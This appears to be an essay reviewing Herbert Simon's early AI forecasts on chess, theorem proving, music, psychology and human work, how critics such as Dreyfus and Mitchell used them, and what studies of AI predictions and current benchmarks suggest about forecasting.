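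Nobody disputes the importance of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but says in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

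If "discover and prove" means that the computer must also think of the theorem, none of the three proofs qualifies, because people had posed all three problems. Simon probably meant something looser, since he told Stewart that the Logic Theorist would "discover proofs". On that reading, the Robbins proof fulfilled the forecast in 1996 if Robbins's question is important enough, and the Riemann proof thirty years later clearly met the requirement of importance.

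In the 1970s, Simon helped write BACON, a program that discovered patterns in data but did not prove what it found. Given the planets' distances from the sun (*D*) and the times they take to go around it (*P*), BACON found that both rose together, so it computed *P*/*D* and then *P*/*D*². Neither was constant, but one rose as the other fell, so BACON multiplied them and got *P*²/*D*³, which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states. BACON's methods were few and simple, but people had already chosen the two quantities that mattered, and Kepler had published the law in 1619.

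### Music that critics accept

Simon told Stewart that he had tested the music forecast by playing recordings of the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata* to several professional musicians without identifying the pieces. He said the musicians had found the music aesthetically interesting, and asked, "So what's subjective?"

The *Illiac Suite* predates the forecast. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson finished it in 1956 at the University of Illinois. For much of the piece, their computer picked notes at random and rejected any that broke the rules of counterpoint. Simon had already cited a judge who found ILLIAC's music "aesthetically interesting" in the 1957 address, as reprinted by Conversable Economist, just before he forecast something better. The *Computer Cantata*, from 1963, at least falls within the decade. But Simon was still offering the same verdict, "aesthetically interesting",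 and he now cited musicians rather than critics.

Later music programs did better. In the 1990s an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach, one by a music professor and one by David Cope's program, which recombined patterns from Bach's works. Most listeners thought that Bach had written the program's piece and that the computer had written the professor's. Services such as Suno now produce whole songs, with vocals, from a written description. In a 2025 survey by the streaming company Deezer and the pollster Ipsos, 97% of listeners failed a blind test in which they tried to tell fully AI-generated tracks from human ones.

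None of this shows when Simon's forecast about music came true, if it has. Listeners may be unable to tell whether a person or a computer made a song and still not think it is good, and plenty of human music has little aesthetic value. Critics may mark a piece down because they know a computer composed it. If they don't know, they may be praising the taste of whoever picked the best of a hundred attempts. The forecast has probably come true by now, but Simon never said which critics, or how many, would have to agree.

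### Theories of the mind

Simon admitted to Stewart that one could "quibble about the word *most*" in his psychology forecast. He pointed to the General Problem Solver, which he and Newell wrote in the late 1950s as a successor to the Logic Theorist. It extended the earlier program's difference-reducing method to problems outside logic, such as getting to the airport. Simon said psychologists widely accepted the program.

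The record of the 1960s counts against Simon's forecast for psychology. Gigerenzer and Goldstein examined the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which should have welcomed the new computational psychology early because George Miller, one of its champions, had co-founded the center. As late as 1969 the center ran no simulations of thinking. Its computer was in use for 83 hours in an average week of 1965–66, and 56 of those hours went on debugging and maintenance. Simon recalled that most of the younger psychologists at his own university "did not become believers".

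Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that psychologists accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only once they had personal computers on their desks, from the late 1970s on. Simon read a draft of this argument and found it convincing, which is hard to reconcile with his telling Stewart that the forecast had come true by 1967.

The longer version of the forecast, which also allowed qualitative statements about programs, eventually did better. By the 1980s much of psychology described memory and attention as information processing. Some researchers write their theories as programs, but most psychological theories are still expressed in words or statistical models. In 1960 Simon also predicted that in much less than twenty-five years there would be a well-tested theory of how thinking interacts with emotion. In 1994 he told Stewart that simulations of emotion were still "much more gross" than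 simulations of thinking.

### Any work a man can do

In a 1960 essay, Simon predicted that computers would match the brain's problem-solving ability within about a decade. Langlois remarks that the 1970s are not remembered for this. Simon's wider forecast, that machines would be able to do any human work, had not come true by 1980 or 1985 either.

Simon's remarks in 1983 show how far off the forecast was. Staples reports that he considered Caduceus, a program for diagnosing internal diseases, good enough for a doctor to consult on a difficult case. But a robot that could look around a room and count the people in it was still at or beyond the frontier. He thought enthusiasts had oversold robotics "a little bit" for the short run, and that it was much easier to automate a college professor than a bulldozer operator. In 1997 he and Munakata wrote that computers were "still far behind people"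 in complex everyday environments.

The Remote Labor Index is one of the better measures of how much remote work AI can do now. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as design, animation and data analysis, and evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

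That is a very fast rise, and much of the work is what Simon called ill-structured. In *Artificial intelligence*, Simon (1995) still thought that human search methods were "absolutely essential" for such problems. The models that now do this work learned from huge amounts of data rather than from heuristics written by programmers.

Even so, the best agent fell short of the professional on most of the projects. The projects are also the easier part of many jobs to hand over, because someone has already specified what is needed. The index leaves out work that depends on talking to the client or belonging to a team and, most importantly, physical work. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but no machine can take over a day's work from a plumber or a nurse. Simon's forecast that machines would be capable of "any work a man can do" is therefore still unfulfilled more than forty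 years after its deadline. He was right, though, that machines would advance in mental work before physical work.

### Why the dates were wrong

Hans Berliner, a strong player who later wrote chess programs at Carnegie Mellon, recalled laughing when he heard the chess forecast. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* reproduces the memoir in which he says this. He had read about the program behind the forecast, which had never played a tournament game, and saw nothing like the play needed even at master level. Simon was extrapolating from the fact that such programs worked at all. Their quality of play, which Berliner was judging, was the better guide to how long the remaining progress would take.

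The distance was so great because possibilities multiply with each move. Simon explained to Stewart that with 20 legal moves per turn, a player who looks one move ahead for each side has 400 possibilities to consider, and 8,000 after one more move. Good heuristics make the multiplier smaller, but the possibilities still multiply, as the Logic Theorist's running times had already suggested.

Simon told Stewart that his "alibi" for the delay in chess was that he had expected a huge increase in effort, which never came. More programmers would surely have helped, but they probably could not have met the deadline. Hsu (1999) estimates in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what a Deep Blue chip did for each position. At about 15,000 operations a second, the JOHNNIAC, on which Simon's group ran its programs, would have managed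 roughly 70 positions in three minutes. Deep Blue was over 300 million times faster, a gap of about 28 doublings. Computers would have had to double in speed every four months to close that gap in ten years. Closing it over forty years took one doubling every 17 months, close to the rate at which computing actually improved. Deep Blue's speed was not strictly necessary, since later programs beat world champions on ordinary desktop machines, but nobody in 1967 had those programs or anything like a modern desktop machine. Simon said in 1983 that only in the previous five or ten years had computing become cheap enough to make many AI schemes worth their cost.

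The other shortage was knowledge, which Simon's research helped to reveal. He and William Chase showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A grandmaster placed about 24 of 25 pieces correctly, and a weekend player six or seven. When the pieces were arranged at random, the grandmaster did hardly better than the weekend player. Grandmasters do well on real positions because they recognize an enormous number of familiar patterns, not because they have better eyesight or memory in general. A program needs those patterns too if it is to search as little as they do.

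Tasks outside chess require even more knowledge. Langlois borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of going to the refrigerator to make a midnight snack. People find this trivial because they already know a great deal about food, doors and plates, and ignore nearly all irrelevant possibilities. A computer starts with none of this. By 1997 Simon and Munakata had concluded that programmers could not supply the patterns by hand and that machines would have to learn them. Arthur Samuel's checkers program was already learning from experience in the late 1950s, but learning on the scale that ordinary work requires became possible only with far more data and computing power.

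### Simon's defense

Simon never accepted that the forecasts had failed. In September 1998 the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to ask where he had published the one about chess. In his reply (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said he would make them again in an equivalent position, for the same reasons, and added "(Some people never seem to learn.)".

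This score is not tenable if the forecasts are judged by the dates Simon set. By November 1967 computers had not come close to the chess title, had produced only a minor lemma, and had changed the minds of only a minority of psychologists. Only the music forecast is arguable, and only if the opinion of a few musicians counts as acceptance by critics. When Simon summarized the forecasts for Stewart, he made them easier to meet. He changed "considerable aesthetic value" to "aesthetic interest" and no longer required the computer to discover its theorem or the theorem to be new.

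Simon deserves more credit for his chess forecast than he usually gets. In 1994, when Kasparov was still well ahead of every machine in serious play, Simon said that his ten-year forecast from 1957 was off by a factor of four and that it would take forty years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the forecast.

Simon told Berliner that another reason for making such predictions was that they galvanized a field towards important goals. There is some truth in this. Simon encouraged Berliner to come to Carnegie Mellon, and hired George Baylor, then a student who mainly played chess, to work on chess programs. A later group at Carnegie Mellon built Deep Thought, and its designers went on to build Deep Blue at IBM. But a goal can inspire people without a deadline. Simon liked to compare his forecasts with Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight, but Leonardo did not predict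 when people would fly.

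## How the forecasts came to be used as a warning

Simon's forecasts had deadlines, and critics pointed to those deadlines before they passed. In December 1965, two years before the four predictions of 1957 were due, Dreyfus quoted them near the start of his RAND paper. He hoped that AI researchers would meet in November 1967 to "measure their vision against reality".

Dreyfus surveyed work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". Translation was the most expensive example. Researchers had an automatic dictionary by 1954, but five government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years without getting good automatic translation. In geometry, Herbert Gelernter's program proved school theorems in 1959. In 1960 he wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would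 be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but that did not happen.

Dreyfus also explained why programs did well at some tasks and stalled at others. A chess player first notices that something looks promising, such as an undefended rook, and only then works through the possible moves. Programs could only work through moves, so they stalled at tasks that required noticing what mattered. On this view, early successes were not steps towards general intelligence. Dreyfus remarked that the first man to climb a tree could just as well have claimed progress towards flight to the moon. He went much further than disputing Simon's dates, concluding that significant progress on the harder tasks would need "computers of an entirely different sort", modeled on the brain.

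### The game against Mac Hack

Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". In 1967 Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play Greenblatt's program, Mac Hack. Papert (1968) reports in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that the program "very roundly trounced" Dreyfus. A newsletter for AI researchers reprinted the game with Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

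This was a fair defense of one sentence, because Mac Hack did not enter a tournament until January 1967. But Dreyfus had also written that the boundary of what computers could do "is near", and Papert asked whether Mac Hack had crossed it. If Dreyfus said no, the boundary was beyond the ability of many human players, and AI researchers had little to fear from it. If he said yes, his way of locating it had failed within two years.

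Papert's best point was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Deep Blue, a digital computer, later showed how much capacity mattered in chess, and that Dreyfus was wrong about the limit. But he was right that Simon's forecast would not come true on time. The game did not change that, since Mac Hack was still far weaker than the world champion when the deadline passed that November.

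### Mitchell and the Archive

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Simon's twenty-year sentence as an early case of overconfidence. She describes a cycle in which AI "springs" of confident prediction and heavy investment give way to "winters" of disappointment and reduced funding, and blames four fallacies:

- People treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence.
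- They assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and that what is hard for people is hard for machines.
- They describe programs with words such as "understand" and "learn", and then believe the words.
- They assume that intelligence is all in the brain and owes little to the body.

Mitchell's first fallacy is Dreyfus's complaint about climbing trees, and it fits Simon well. Her third is close to Bellman's objection of 1958. Her second fits him less well. Mitchell illustrates it with Simon's claim that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, about the time a person needs to recognize their mother. Simon may have underrated perception as a subject for psychology, but in 1960 he had correctly said that eyes, hands and legs would be harder to replace than the brain.

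Mitchell concludes that predictions of human-level AI reflect people's biases and their poor understanding of intelligence. She leaves open whether larger networks and more data will be enough, and does not conclude that human-level AI is impossible. She thought the cycle was likely to continue, but no new winter had arrived by the end of 2026.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists both the chess forecast and the twenty-year sentence as "falsified". The Living Library describes it as an initiative by Patrick Grady. The site's preface gives its purpose as "neither ridicule nor vindication", and says that people should view present predictions in the context of past ones because public forecasts influence research funding and policy. That is a modest use of the forecasts, though the site's web address is less neutral, since it includes the words "boys who cried AI".

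### Two studies of old predictions

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) drew on a database of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, so expertise made no visible difference to the spread. Over a third of the forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and Simon's twenty years is in the middle of that range.

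Armstrong and colleagues offer a reason why expertise helped so little. In studies of expert judgment, experts do best when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years may wait twenty years to find out whether they were right.

The study also examined five famous predictions in detail, none of them Simon's. It found Dreyfus remarkably prescient but overconfident about the limits of digital computers. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had published many predictions in 1999 for the year 2009. When nine volunteers assessed them, 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Like Simon, Kurzweil judged his own forecasts generously, and one of his own reviews counted 102 of 108 as correct. The study's main advice was to trust explicit models over experts' intuition and to be less certain of everything.

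Muehlhauser (2016) studied old forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that wanted to know whether past hype was a reason to discount present predictions. He read histories of AI, traced many published forecasts to their original sources, and asked what he would have believed at the time. He found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how much hype the best-known quotations contain. He thought Dreyfus was largely correct in his criticisms of 1960s methods, and "for roughly the right reasons".

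Neither study shows that Simon was typical of researchers in his day. Muehlhauser found similar optimism in Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, and in the mathematician I. J. Good, who guessed in 1962 that machines could take over the hardest problems of science by 1978. But most early AI publications gave no timetable, and doubters may have had less reason to write one down. After hearing John McCarthy and Minsky at a 1961 panel, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, said he was "not at all converted". The earliest survey, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said longer. By then Simon's timetable was a minority view, though some respondents may have been more hopeful in 1960.

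Even individual researchers are hard to classify, so picking one quotation from each pioneer can make the whole group look either reckless or careful. Mitchell quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, as "confidently" expecting something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser counts Shannon as a doubter, because he wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Yet in his 1986 reply to Dreyfus, McCarthy recalled that he had always thought AI would probably be difficult.

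### Errors in the retelling

Some common errors in dating the forecasts are harmless, because the forecasts failed on any of the dates given. The Archive dates the chess forecast to 1958, when the address appeared in print, and so checks it in 1968 instead of 1967. It dates the twenty-year forecast to 1965, while Muehlhauser, who quotes the surrounding passage, gives 1960.

The Archive also wrongly says that by 1985 "the second AI winter was underway", as does AGIRecord, its separate entry on Simon. AI was booming at the time. According to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn of what might follow the boom, and Mitchell puts the start of that winter in the late 1980s. The error suggests that Simon's deadline passed amid a collapse, when companies were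 in fact eagerly buying AI that did only narrow jobs.

Another of the Archive's entries is a 1970 prediction, attributed to Minsky, that a machine would have average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". The quotation comes from a *Life* magazine article, and Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes feats that the robot it profiled could not perform.

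The most misleading error is dropping the economic half of Simon's position. In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, the sentence about "any work that a man can do" begins with "Technologically". In the next, which begins with "Economically", Simon says people will keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as handling rough surroundings, operating earth-moving equipment and serving others face to face. Muehlhauser thinks this makes it less clear that Simon meant human-level AI. That seems too generous, because people can have a comparative advantage even over machines that do everything better. The technical forecast was as bold as it sounds, but readers who see only that sentence may think Simon expected machines to take everyone's job, when he argued the opposite.

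### Langlois's defense of the 1960 essay

Langlois thinks the economic half of Simon's forecasts deserves more attention than the technical half. In 2002 he wrote that the predictions in Simon's 1960 essay on managing corporations "hold up remarkably well", referring to those about how people and machines would divide the work. He agreed that Simon's dates for technical advances were wrong.

Simon had expected automation to move people out of routine production and into maintenance, design, management and personal service, and thought "perhaps more of us will be salesmen". Langlois saw this as a description of the service economy that had arrived forty years later. He argued that machines would take over predictable work and leave people to deal with surprises, because machines and people can handle different kinds of variety. Dell's automated system, for example, could build a computer from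 any combination of parts on its menu, but a customer who wanted something else needed a person.

Langlois also argued that machines would remain "idiots-savants", each good at a narrow range of tasks, because specialized machines are cheaper than flexible ones. This argument has held up less well, since a single AI model can now write software, analyze data and answer questions nobody anticipated. Simon's list still describes many of the jobs people have in 2026, but the narrowness of machines is no longer a good explanation for why people have those jobs.

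### What a missed date is evidence of

Simon's record is a good reason to distrust experts' dates, especially when they extrapolate from a few early successes, but it does little to show that what they predicted cannot happen. Suppose someone in 1957 thought there was a 50% chance that a computer could ever play chess at world-champion level and, if so, a 5% chance that one would do it within ten years. When 1967 passed without a computer champion, that person should have lowered the 50% only to about 49%. Someone who had trusted Simon and put the ten-year chance at 90% should have lowered the 50% to about 9%. The failure looks like strong evidence of impossibility only to someone who believed the date, and that person would have been wrong to conclude that a computer could probably never play at that level.

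Famous quotations are also a selected sample. People remember Simon's sentence partly because its forecast was so wrong. The Archive includes failed forecasts and ones that are still open, but has no category for correct ones, so it cannot show how often forecasters are right.

Sceptics have also been wrong, and not only about chess. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checks the claims of a present-day critic who called the technology industry a "dying ecosystem" and named Google and Microsoft. Revenue at Google's parent company grew 15% in 2025 and 23% in the first half of 2026. The journalist Dylan Matthews knew several people who staked their careers on AI about a decade ago, and he thought this was "a pretty bad bet". In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he admits that he was badly wrong.

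These are selected examples too. It is fairer to choose the forecasters before looking at their results, as Luu did in another study by starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Even then, many old forecasts are too vague to score, as Muehlhauser found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). Simon's phrase "considerable aesthetic value" is a good example.

### What forecasters have now

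Forecasters today have records to learn from. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Open Philanthropy (2023) commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus and could score 69 of them by June 2023. Simon lacked this feedback, though it mostly concerns shorter periods than his forecasts did.

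Today's forecasters also have measured trends to work from. In 1957 Simon had a few programs and about two years of results. Gordon Moore did not publish his observation about the steady growth of computing until 1965. Armstrong and colleagues attribute much of Kurzweil's success to extending such trends. With the Remote Labor Index, forecasters can now track AI performance on paid work.

But forecasters today share Simon's main difficulty, which is that nobody knows how far there is to go. A trend on an index of freelance projects can suggest when machines will complete nearly all of those projects, but not when they will be able to do a nurse's job. Experts in surveys have predicted some advances too late and others too early. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* shows that experts expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python by 2026, and it did so in 2021. They expected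 machines to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021, which had not happened when the table appeared.

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish progress that needs only effort, which people can often predict, from progress that needs a new insight, which they usually cannot. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, and in 2014 they asked how anyone would predict when it would be solved. They were right that the date was hard to predict, but that did not mean it was far away. Alpöge's proof with Claude, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, came only twelve years later.
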